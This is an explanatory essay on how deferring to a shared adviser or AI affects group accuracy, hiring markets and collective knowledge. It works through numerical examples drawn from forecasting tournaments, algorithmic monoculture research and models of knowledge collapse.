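The tipping point comes when voters defer one sixth of the time, the same limit as for voters who copy an opinion leader. It depends on the voters' accuracy and not on the adviser's, so a better adviser doesn't make it safe to defer more often. A better adviser does limit the damage, because the majority's accuracy falls only to the adviser's. Very light deference is harmless. If the 101 voters follow the adviser 2 percent of the time, their majority's accuracy even rises by about a quarter of a percentage point.

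Small groups should follow this adviser. A majority of 15 such voters is right 78.7 percent of the time and a majority of 17 is right 80.1 percent, so the adviser is more accurate than any group smaller than 17.

These results assume independent voters. The earlier voters who met both misleading and favourable cases were also right 60 percent of the time on average, but their majority could never be right more than 75 percent of the time. An adviser who is right 80 percent of the time therefore beats that majority at any size. If those voters follow the adviser half the time, a large majority improves from 75 to 80 percent, provided that the adviser isn't misled by the same cases. The same amount of deference that makes the independent crowd less accurate therefore helps this one, even though the members of both are equally accurate on average.

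The group can do better than either the adviser or the majority alone if the 101 voters vote without seeing the advice and the adviser then overrules them only when their majority leads by three votes or fewer. This raises their accuracy from 97.9 to 98.4 percent. The cutoff is three votes because the adviser's answer has odds of 4 to 1 of being right, while with independent voters a three-vote lead has odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and a five-vote lead has odds of about 7.6 to 1.

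### Separate decisions and searches

When people act separately and their losses add up, the expected loss depends only on accuracy. Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat one patient with the same condition. On their own, they independently choose the wrong treatment 10 percent of the time, while an adviser would be wrong 5 percent of the time. Following the adviser halves each patient's risk and reduces the expected number of badly treated patients from 100 to 50.

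Correlation changes only the spread. If N people each err with probability e, and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes is

√(N × e(1 − e) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ))

For the independent doctors, the standard deviation is about 9, so the total will nearly always be between 70 and 130. If everyone follows the adviser, ρ is 1 and the standard deviation is about 218, because the total is either 0 or 1,000.

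The adviser can lose its advantage if many mistakes at once do more harm than the same number scattered over time, for example because the hospitals run out of beds. In this example, the adviser is still the better choice unless 1,000 simultaneous mistakes do more than twice the harm of 1,000 scattered ones. The calculation also changes when one decision affects another, as when several employers compete for the same candidates.

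Independence helps far more in a search. If each of n people fails with probability q, the chance that they all fail is qⁿ when they search independently, but q when they share one method. If each person fails 80 percent of the time, eight people searching independently are more likely to succeed than an adviser who fails 20 percent of the time. It takes 14 people to beat an adviser who fails 5 percent of the time, and 21 to beat one who fails 1 percent of the time.

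As in a vote, shared blind spots can reverse the result. If 10 percent of problems are beyond every person in the group, no number of people can reduce the failure rate below 10 percent, so an adviser who fails 5 percent of the time does better than a group of any size. But if the group can recognise a good solution, it has little reason to choose between the adviser and the people, because it can use both. Adding one person who ignores the adviser and fails independently 80 percent of the time cuts the combined failure rate from 5 to 4 percent.

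### When a weaker judge still helps

The economists Bates and Granger (1969) studied how much weight to give each of two forecasts, using their past errors. Suppose that both are unbiased, the stronger has a typical error of s, the weaker has a typical error of t, and their errors have correlation ρ. If the weaker forecast gets weight w and the stronger gets 1 − w, the expected squared error of the combination is

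(1 − w)²s² + w²t² + 2w(1 − w)ρst

When w is very small, its square hardly matters, and the expression is close to s² − 2ws(s − ρt). A little weight on the weaker forecast therefore reduces the error if ρt is less than s, or

ρ < s/t

A weaker judge adds value as long as the error correlation is below the ratio of the stronger judge's typical error to the weaker's. The best weight is

w = (s² − ρst)/(s² + t² − 2ρst)

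For a stronger judge with a typical error of 10 and a weaker one with a typical error of 20, the ratio is 0.5.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the weaker judge | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 11% | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10 |
| 0.8 | −33% | 8.9 |

The negative weight in the last row is correct, because at a correlation of 0.8 the weaker judge tends to err in the same direction as the stronger one, but further. If the truth is 100 and the stronger judge says 110 while the weaker says 130, starting at 110 and moving away from 130 by a third of the 20-unit gap gives 103.3. Few people would trust this correction in practice, since it makes the estimate worse if the correlation turns out to be lower than expected.

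Unlike the best weighting, a plain average of two judges can be less accurate than the stronger judge alone. When their errors are independent, averaging helps only if the weaker judge's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the stronger one's. In the example it is twice as large, so a plain average would raise the typical error from 10 to 11.2.

In their own example, Bates and Granger used two statistical methods to predict how many miles airline passengers flew in each month of 1953. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reprints the mean squared errors, which were 196 and 188 for the two methods and 150 for their simple average. If neither method was biased, these figures imply an error correlation of about 0.56. The ratio of their typical errors was 0.98, so combining the methods could still reduce the error substantially even though they often erred in the same direction.

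Forecasters have struggled to get the full benefit of the best weights. The econometrician Elliott calls it a basic puzzle that plain averages do so well against combinations that use correlations, and notes that Bates and Granger had already seen this in 1969. Clemen (1989) reports in *Combining forecasts* that *The Financial Times* regularly printed plain averages of economic forecasts in the 1980s. Plain averages do well partly because people have to estimate the best weights from a limited record. At a correlation of 0.3, the best weight on the weaker judge is 11 percent, which lowers the typical error only from 10 to 9.8. Overestimating that weight at 30 percent raises the error to 10.5, which is worse than ignoring the weaker judge.

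The rule is still useful for deciding whom to consult. A colleague who copies the adviser has an error correlation of 1 with it and adds nothing, however competent the colleague is. A less accurate colleague who uses different information may be worth a small weight. Some builders of AI forecasters already choose models on this basis. Metaculus's report on a spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting bots describes one by Jan Flatley-Feldman that combines several leading models and includes Grok because its errors have a low correlation with the others'. The bot came 11th out of 173 and was the best open-source bot.

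### Small groups of good judges

A middle option between relying on one adviser and averaging a whole crowd is to average a few good judges. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Mannes, Soll and Larrick proposed ranking judges by a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on several recent questions, and averaging the estimates of the top five. They tested this in simulations and on 90 existing datasets. Averaging the top five did well across a wide range of settings, whereas averaging everyone and relying on one judge each did well in some settings and badly in others.

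Error correlation helps explain why so few are enough. Suppose a crowd of 50 unbiased people contains five with a typical error of 10 and 45 with a typical error of 20.

| Error correlation between any two people | Average of the best five | Average of all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.4 | 7.2 | 12.2 |

If errors are independent, the 45 weaker judges are worth including in the average because their mistakes cancel. At a correlation of 0.4, they share too much of their error and make the average worse. Averaging the five stronger judges is also safer than relying on the single best one, whose good record may partly be luck.

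The Metaculus bots fit this pattern. In spring 2026, the top bot scored 4.5 points per question below a team of professional human forecasters. Teams of the best two to ten bots scored about 2 points below, with no clear difference between those sizes. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at around 50 bots. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots were almost level with the professionals, while a team of all 274 was 12 points behind. If the weaker bots' errors had been independent and unbiased, pooling should have cancelled most of them.

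### AI against human forecasters

The fair comparison for an AI adviser is with the people who would otherwise make the judgement, rather than with an ideal independent crowd, because no such crowd exists. Forecasting provides good evidence for this comparison, because people and machines answer the same questions and their answers can later be checked against what happened.

Real forecasting crowds predict well but share biases. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but the crowds systematically overestimated or underestimated outcomes in some very important areas.

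Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of ten bots. It picks the bots by their scores on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team, and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. On yes/no questions, the score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. A lead of 20 points means giving about 22 percent more probability to the actual outcome. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average score per question in each season:

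| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The large human lead of 2025 has gone, and the summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). That doesn't prove the teams are equally good. In spring, on 99 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 4.9 points behind the professionals to 2.4 points ahead of them.

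Individually, the best people still did better than the best bots. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, and four of the ten did so in summer. In spring, the professionals averaged about 23 points each and the ten highest-placed bots about 17, but the two teams were only 1.25 points apart. Pooling therefore helped the bots more, probably because it cancelled more noise in their individual forecasts.

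These bots also differ from the common adviser that most people consult. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, searches several news and research services, uses models from more than one company and combines the results of repeated runs. Metaculus's own bots, which each give one model a news summary and a standard prompt, all finished outside the top ten that season. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for a forecast shouldn't expect it to be as accurate as the ten-bot team.

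In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot called laertes led with 661 points, while the highest-placed person had 621, and that AI agents held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

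The Cup is weaker evidence about crowds because it ranks entrants individually. An AI can beat every person in a contest and still lose to the median of their forecasts. The relevant comparison is with the Metaculus community forecast. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander interprets Metaculus's results as showing that AI was approaching that forecast by May 2026 but was still far from the professionals. The summer team's results suggest that the best AI systems have improved since then, or that a team of bots is much better than a single one.

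Other evidence comes from ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the median public forecaster ranked only 22nd by October 2025. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above that median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so they and the newest models answered different questions, and the comparison adjusts for this.

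Another problem with the market questions is that the forecasters could see the crowd's current estimate. *The copier line* compares 527 ForecastBench entrants with the market price they were shown. It finds that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. An AI could therefore match the superforecasters on these questions largely by repeating the human crowd's estimate. Such an AI is a useful adviser, but it cannot replace the crowd because it needs the crowd's estimate to copy.

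Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly objects that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves. It describes how superforecasters rightly kept their forecast about the US Federal Reserve steady when the news contained no actual signal from the bank. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and it concedes that its comparisons with language models use a small sample. It also cites Metaculus's reports that professionals had won "by a large margin", but the two tournaments of 2026 have made those reports out of date. The objection about copying doesn't apply to the Metaculus teams in the same way, because the bots there couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

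If the two teams are equally accurate, so that the ratio of their typical errors is 1, averaging their forecasts gives a lower expected squared error than choosing either team's forecast, unless their errors are perfectly correlated. The reduction is 10 percent at a correlation of 0.8 and 25 percent at 0.5.

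## Shared rankings when organisations compete for the same candidates

When employers follow the same ranking, only one of them can hire the top candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared ranking can therefore lower the total quality of firms' hires, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own evaluator. Doctors who follow the same adviser don't have this problem, because one doctor's choice of treatment leaves it available for everyone else's patients.

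In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm chooses between its own evaluator, whose mistakes are independent, and a more accurate ranking that both firms can use. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest available candidate on its ranking.

Suppose the true order of three candidates is Ann, Ben, Cal. Ann is outstanding and the other two are almost equally ordinary, so all that matters is whether a firm gets Ann. In the Mallows model of ranking errors, which Kleinberg and Raghavan use among others, a ranking becomes φ times less likely for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Let φ be 3 for the firms' own evaluators and 3.3 for the common ranking. An evaluator then puts Ann first 69.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent for the common ranking.

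If the common ranking were no better than the evaluators, the firm that hires second would be more likely to get Ann by using an independent ranking. When both firms use the common ranking, the second firm always gets the candidate ranked second, who is Ann 23.1 percent of the time. With an independent ranking, it gets its own first choice whenever the two rankings disagree about who is best, and its second choice only when they agree. This raises its chance of getting Ann to 25.7 percent.

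Kleinberg and Raghavan's result depends on two conditions:

- When two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on each is better, on average, than the second choice on the same ranking.
- The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because such a rival is more likely to leave the best candidate behind.

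The example meets both conditions. When the second firm uses its own evaluator, it gets Ann 25.7 percent of the time if the first firm also used its own evaluator, but only 23.7 percent of the time if the first firm used the more accurate common ranking.

A firm doesn't know in advance whether it will hire first or second. Averaged over both cases, its chance of hiring Ann is:

| Firm uses | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the common ranking |
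|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 47.5% | 46.5% |
| The common ranking | 49.0% | 46.7% |

Each firm does better with the common ranking, whatever its rival does. If the rival uses it, a firm that also adopts it is 2.5 percentage points more likely to hire Ann when it hires first and 2.0 points less likely when it hires second. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each has a 46.7 percent chance of hiring Ann instead of 47.5 percent. The chance that neither hires her rises from 5.0 to 6.6 percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everybody's journey slower.

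They prove that when the two conditions hold, some common ranking that is more accurate than the firms' own evaluators will have this effect, however good those evaluators are. But the range of accuracy that produces it can be narrow. In the example, the effect occurs only when the common ranking puts Ann first between about 71 and 75 percent of the time. Above that, the ranking's greater accuracy outweighs the loss of independence.

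The conditions do not always hold. In one standard model of ranking errors, independence makes no difference to the second firm, and in another case, with 15 candidates, that firm does better using its rival's ranking. The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are also modest, at about 4 percent of total quality in one example with three candidates and about 0.2 percent in another with three firms and four candidates.

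### A limit on the loss

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, worked out how large the loss can get with any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the earlier paper.) They proved that in an equilibrium, where no firm can do better by switching rankings on its own, the total value of the hires is at least half of the most that the firms could achieve with the rankings available to them.

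The proof compares the equilibrium with the best arrangement, keeping the firms in the same order:

1. Take the candidate whom each firm would hire in the best arrangement. When the firm's turn comes in the equilibrium, an earlier firm has either taken that candidate or left them available.
2. The taken candidates all have jobs in the equilibrium, so its total value is at least theirs.
3. If the candidate is still available, the firm could switch to the ranking it uses in the best arrangement. It would then hire that candidate or somebody higher on the ranking, who is at least as good on average. Since no firm gains by switching, the equilibrium's total is also at least the value of the available candidates.
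4. The taken and available candidates together make up the best total, so one of the two groups is worth at least half of it.

In the example with Ann, the equilibrium reaches 98 percent of the best total, which the firms would get if only one of them used the common ranking. But losses can be close to half. Suppose 10 firms choose from 1,024 candidates, of whom one is worth 100, another is worth 80 and the rest are worth nothing. One shared ranking always puts the best candidate first and everyone else in random order. Another always puts both good candidates in the top ten, but in random places.

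If all the firms use the second ranking, they hire both good candidates, for a total of 180. If they all use the first, they nearly always hire only the best one, and the total averages about 101. Yet no single firm gains by switching from the first ranking to the second, because it would swap a one-in-ten chance of the best candidate for roughly the same chance of the other good one.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude from the bound that a common ranking can do only modest harm if firms are free to reject it. But the bound allows a loss of almost half the value, which is not modest. The small losses in less contrived examples are better support for their conclusion.

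The guarantee also requires each ranking to be at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever the other candidates appear. Otherwise the third step of the proof fails, because a higher-ranked candidate might be worse on average than a lower-ranked one. Systematic bias can cause this. For example, a ranking that marks down all candidates with employment gaps may usually put strong candidates with gaps below weaker candidates without them.

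If the right order is always at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the best total is at most 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times the equilibrium total. When the right order can be only half as likely as the wrong one, the equilibrium is guaranteed a fifth of the best total, down from half when δ = 0. If the bias has no limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, so no fixed fraction is guaranteed.

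The bound also assumes that no hire has a negative value. When Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for workers who cost more than they produce, they can construct cases in which the highest possible total value is positive but the total at equilibrium is negative.

Both models let firms hire one at a time, so each firm knows who is still available. A shared score can cause much more waste when firms choose at the same time. If ten firms can each interview one candidate and all choose the top scorer, they fill at most one job. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that firms spread their interviews across more candidates when they anticipate this crowding. When there are many firms with few interviews each, they fill almost as many jobs as a central planner could. But a firm can't easily tell from its own hiring record which candidates its rivals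 are pursuing, so the platform that supplies the scores would have to provide this information.

### Who is left without a job

Average quality doesn't show what happens to the people whom firms reject. A good candidate can recover from one evaluator's mistake by applying elsewhere, but a mistake in a shared ranking follows the candidate from firm to firm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term outcome homogenisation for the extent to which the same people get a bad outcome from every decision-maker. They measure it as

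share of people whom everyone rejects / product of the separate rejection rates

If two employers each reject half of all applicants and decide independently, both will reject about 25 percent. If both actually reject 40 percent, the ratio of observed to expected double rejections is 1.6. The 25 percent baseline accounts for how often each employer rejects people but not for differences in applicants' ability, so the ratio can exceed 1 just because both employers correctly reject the same unqualified people.

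Bommasani and colleagues tested whether shared components raise the ratio. They trained models on census data to predict different facts about the same people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records usually failed the same individuals more often than models trained on separate samples, even though the two groups of models were almost equally accurate. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. Image classifiers built on one such model failed on the same pictures less often than classifiers trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. All these tests used standard datasets, so they can't show how often real employers reject the same people.

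A shared mistake does not necessarily leave more people without work. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which firms fill a fixed number of jobs. The same number of applicants miss out whether or not the firms use a common algorithm, but using one changes which applicants miss out.

In the model, each firm's score for an applicant is the applicant's true value plus noise. If the firms use a common algorithm, the noise is the same at every firm; otherwise it is independent across firms. All firms have the same cutoff, and applicants take the job they like best among the firms where they clear it. When the noise is independent, an applicant needs only one lucky score to get a job, so the cutoff has to be higher to keep the number of hires the same.

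Suppose that 25 firms have jobs for half of the applicants, true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the noise is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5. The results for applicants at different percentiles of true value, where a higher percentile is better, are:

| Applicant's percentile | Common score: any job | Separate scores: any job | Separate scores: first-choice job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th | 20% | 0% | 0% |
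| 40th | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 60th | 60% | 98% | 14% |
| 80th | 80% | over 99% | 34% |

With a common score, everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, because a score that clears one firm's cutoff clears them all. The applicant at the 60th percentile therefore has a 60 percent chance of getting their first choice and a 40 percent chance of getting no job. With separate scores, the same applicant almost certainly gets a job, but probably not their first choice. Applicants below the middle do better with the common score, since some of them get jobs through its mistakes that would otherwise go to stronger candidates.

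When organisations score candidates separately, applying to more places also improves a candidate's chance of getting a job, which favours people who can afford more applications. With a common score, extra applications don't improve that chance.

As long as very large errors are rare, separate scores sort applicants almost perfectly as the number of firms grows, however noisy each firm's score is. Hedden and Raghavan cite a later paper by Peng and Garg showing that if large errors are common enough, hiring becomes practically random, because jobs go to the applicants with the luckiest scores.

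It also requires independent errors, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that employers read the same CVs and share prejudices about looks and accents. With few firms, the gain is smaller. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two firms in which half of all applicants are highly productive. If both firms judge applicants by their CVs, 69 percent of their hires are highly productive, compared with 73 percent if one firm uses equally informative letters instead.

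A common ranking could also combine the information from every firm's separate evaluation. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulated markets with 1,000 candidates, a common ranking based on the average of all the firms' evaluations did best, separate evaluations did slightly worse, and an ordinary common ranking did worst. However, the averaged ranking would still require paying for every evaluation.

The conclusion that the same number of people miss out depends on the number of jobs being fixed. Lenders, for example, don't have a fixed number of loans. If every lender overlooks the same rare group of creditworthy people, as in the example from Cohen and colleagues, those people go without credit, and other people don't necessarily get loans in their place.

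### Evidence from employers and lenders

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest field study of repeated rejection. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, all screened by the company pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model compared their play with that of people already doing the job. Different positions mostly had different models, but pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for up to 330 days and reused them for later applications.

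The models turned down about 42 percent of applications. If their decisions had been independent, about 3 percent of people who applied for four positions would have received no recommendation, but 10 percent received none. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4 percent received no recommendation, compared with about one in 6,000 expected from independent decisions.

People who keep getting rejected also keep applying, which could inflate these figures. But Bommasani and colleagues also found an excess in a simulation that used 495 of the models to score 939 randomly chosen applicants. Every applicant would have passed at least 52 of the models. When the simulated applicants applied to random selections of plausible positions, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

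This is strong evidence that the models' decisions were correlated, but not that their mistakes were. The researchers had no measure of applicants' ability, and separate employers would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. For comparison, they used an earlier experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment matched the independence baseline almost exactly. But the experimenters had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in ability that lead employers to agree about real people. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess came from using one supplier.

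It is also unclear how many people missed out on a job as a result. An applicant whom pymetrics didn't recommend was unlikely to get any further, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing a screen is worth little unless it leads to a job, and letting more people through doesn't create more jobs.

Employers who use language models may run a similar risk even if their models come from different companies, because those models often make the same mistakes. Ballestero and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Houser and colleagues in which language models agreed with one another about CVs more than human-resources professionals did.

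*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online platform. The platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. A ranking based on such a model could put a woman below a slightly riskier man more often than not, a kind of bias that weakens the guarantee of half the best total. The audit covered only one lender, so it can't show whether other lenders turned down the same people.

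## How deferring to AI can deplete collective knowledge

People who work something out for themselves often leave evidence that others can use. A doctor who tries a treatment finds out whether it works, and a programmer who asks a question on a public website leaves the answer for the next person. Someone who simply follows an AI model's advice leaves less behind, so the loss to collective knowledge can build up over the years even when the advice is good.

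Economists call this an information externality, a good or bad effect on other people's knowledge that a person ignores when deciding whether to find something out.

### Information cascades

In 1992, Banerjee's *A simple model of herd behavior* and a theory of fads and customs by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how sensible imitation can hide what people know. Suppose one of two treatments, A or B, is better, and doctors choose between them one after another. Each doctor has a private clue that points to the better treatment 70 percent of the time. Doctors can see what earlier doctors chose, but not their clues or how their patients fared. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a doctor follows their own clue.

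| Doctor | Own clue | Earlier choices | Clues the doctor can infer (A–B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 1–0 | A |
| 2 | A | A | 2–0 | A |
| 3 | B | A, A | 2–1 | A |
| 4 | B | A, A, A | 2–1 | A |
| 5 | B | A, A, A, A | 2–1 | A |

The third doctor would have chosen A whatever their own clue, so the fourth doctor learns nothing from that choice. The fourth and fifth doctors are therefore in the same position as the third. The result is an information cascade, in which all five doctors choose A even though three of the five clues point to B.

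If the first two doctors disagree, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. Eventually a pair agrees and later doctors copy them. The pair is wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 16 percent, and adding more doctors doesn't reduce that risk. If the first 21 doctors had chosen without looking at one another, later doctors could have followed a majority that is right 97 percent of the time. But each of those 21 would have been right only 70 percent of the time, and doctors have little reason to give up the benefit of copying to help strangers.

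An AI adviser can start a cascade with the first person. If the AI is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the doctors' clues, its advice outweighs any single clue. Every doctor should therefore follow it, and later doctors can't learn anything about earlier doctors' clues from their choices. The first four doctors are more accurate than they would have been without the AI, but those from the fifth onwards are less accurate, because without it their accuracy would have climbed towards 84 percent.

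Cascades are fragile, however. If doctors published their clues or their patients' results, the evidence would start to accumulate again.

### How the stock of knowledge runs down

In a cascade people still have their private clues, but they may also stop looking for any. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens then:

1. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as this patient's symptoms.
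2. The effort of learning produces both. People make the effort for the sake of their own case, and as a by-product they add a little to the public stock of general knowledge.
3. An AI that gives good advice about the particular case leaves less to gain from effort, so people make less of it.
4. The public stock receives fewer additions, while changes in the world keep making old knowledge out of date.
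5. Knowing your own case is worth less when general knowledge is poor, so people make even less effort.

The stock X is the precision of general knowledge, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. From one generation to the next it follows

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + λEₜ) + Σ²

where E is everyone's total effort, λ is how much public information a unit of effort produces, and Σ² is how much the world changes. If nobody makes any effort, 1/X grows by Σ² every generation.

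People put in effort until the burden of a little more would equal the gain from it. In the model, effort therefore equals rᵋ, where r is the gain from a little more effort and the elasticity ε measures how strongly people respond to that gain. If ε is 5, halving r cuts effort by 97 percent.

The paper has no numerical example, so the numbers here are invented. Let ε be 5 and Σ² be 0.25. A decision succeeds only if the person judges both the general question and their own case to within one unit. With no effort and no AI, people judge their own case to within one unit 68 percent of the time. A weak AI raises this to 74 percent and a strong one to 92 percent. Each unit of effort adds 4 to the precision of a person's private knowledge and, when everyone makes it, 100 to the public stock of knowledge.

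| Generation | Weak AI: stock | Weak AI: success | Strong AI: stock | Strong AI: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.0 | 70% | 3.0 | 70% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 71% | 3.0 | 84% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 70% | 1.7 | 74% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 70% | 1.2 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 70% | 0.8 | 57% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 70% | 0.4 | 43% |
| 20 | 2.7 | 70% | 0.2 | 32% |

The first generation with the strong AI does very well because it still has the knowledge its predecessors built up. But it cuts its own effort by more than 99 percent, so later generations inherit less knowledge. With the weak AI, the stock of knowledge falls by about a tenth and then holds steady.

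Complete collapse requires two things. The first is that ε, the responsiveness of effort, is above 4. When the stock is very small, the gain from effort is proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X raised to the power ε/2. The effort needed to maintain the stock is proportional to X². If ε is above 4, effort falls faster than the effort needed as the stock shrinks, so a small stock shrinks to zero.

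The second is that the AI is accurate enough. Once its accuracy passes a certain threshold, even a large stock can no longer sustain itself. In the example, the AI reaches that threshold when its advice gets a person's own case right about 83 percent of the time. If ε is below 4, the stock still shrinks as the AI improves, but it doesn't disappear completely at any finite accuracy.

### Why better advice can leave people worse off

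The table shows where the same example settles in the long run. The last column shows welfare, which Acemoglu and colleagues measure as people's success rate minus the cost of their effort.

| Own case right with AI and no effort | Stock | Success | Success minus effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (no AI) | 3.0 | 70% | 65 |
| 74% | 2.7 | 70% | 67 |
| 78% | 2.2 | 69% | 67 |
| 81% | 1.4 | 62% | 62 |
| 84% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

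At first, people benefit because they get similar results with less work. But each further improvement in the AI's advice helps less than the last, and each further loss of general knowledge does more harm, so past some point a better AI lowers welfare.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a regulator might deliberately make the AI's advice less accurate, if necessary after withholding it until the stock of collective knowledge recovers. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that no company wants to make its own product worse and that an international limit on accuracy would be very hard to enforce. They prefer Acemoglu and colleagues' other remedy, pooling human knowledge better. In the model this always raises welfare, though in very large communities the AI accuracy that people can safely tolerate grows only logarithmically with the community's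 size.

### An AI that learns from the people it advises

In that model, the AI never distorts what the public believes. A companion paper, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, considers an AI that trains on people's beliefs after it has already influenced them. Each person starts with one piece of information and then repeatedly averages their belief with those of the people they listen to and with the AI's output. The AI updates by the rule

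new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of current beliefs

so a low ρ means fast updating. Everyone eventually agrees, and the question is how far the agreed belief is from the average of all the original information.

Suppose two thirds of people belong to a majority group and the rest to a minority, and links within a group are ten times as likely as links between groups. Without AI, the majority's information gets 78 percent of the weight in the final belief, instead of the 67 percent its size warrants. Now suppose everyone gives the AI a weight of 20 percent, and ρ is 0.5. If 90 percent of the AI's training weight is on the majority, the majority's share rises to 85 percent. If the training weight matches the size of the groups, the share falls to 71 percent, so the AI helps by reducing the majority's excess weight.

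The right training weights depend on how segregated people are and how much each group relies on the AI, which a developer won't know exactly. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the AI updates faster than a certain threshold, almost no choice of weights improves on having no AI in every case they consider, though some choices do if it updates more slowly. Fast updating feeds the AI's own distortions back into its training data before people can correct them.

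This doesn't mean that fast updating is harmful in every society. The model leaves out the main benefit of fast updating, which is keeping up with new information, because none arrives after the start.

The paper also compares one global AI with local sources, such as specialist models or newspapers, that each learn about one topic from the group that knows about it. Local sources improve learning on every topic, and replacing them with the global AI worsens learning on at least one. The proof assumes that the weight the global AI gives each group doesn't vary by topic. A model that gave more weight to doctors on medicine and to builders on houses would avoid the problem, so the result supports specialised training more than it supports having many separate models.

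### Rogers' paradox

The anthropologist Alan Rogers described a related problem in 1988. In his model, people can learn about a changing world for themselves, which takes effort, or copy someone else. Copying spreads because it is easier, but as it spreads, more of what people copy is out of date. It stops spreading when copiers and learners do equally well, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody could copy.

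Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, applies this to an AI that trains on what people write. Let a correct answer be worth 1, let finding out for yourself cost c, and let each fact change with probability u between one AI model and the next. If the AI is right more than 1 − c of the time, asking it pays better than learning, so more people ask and fewer learn, and the next model is worse. If it is right less often than that, the reverse happens. The AI's accuracy therefore settles at 1 − c, and the share of people who still learn for themselves, when people write all the training text and copying is perfect, is

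u(1 − c)/(c(1 − u))

If c is 0.3 and u is 5 percent, about 12 percent of people keep learning and the AI is right 70 percent of the time. The average payoff is 0.7, the same as without AI. If the AI writes half of the training text, the share of people who have to keep learning doubles to about 25 percent.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) reports the same result from simulations of 1,000 people and an AI that learns from all of them. Easy access to the AI did not raise the population's long-run average. Le summarises a 2026 model by Baumann and colleagues in which welfare can even fall below its level before AI.

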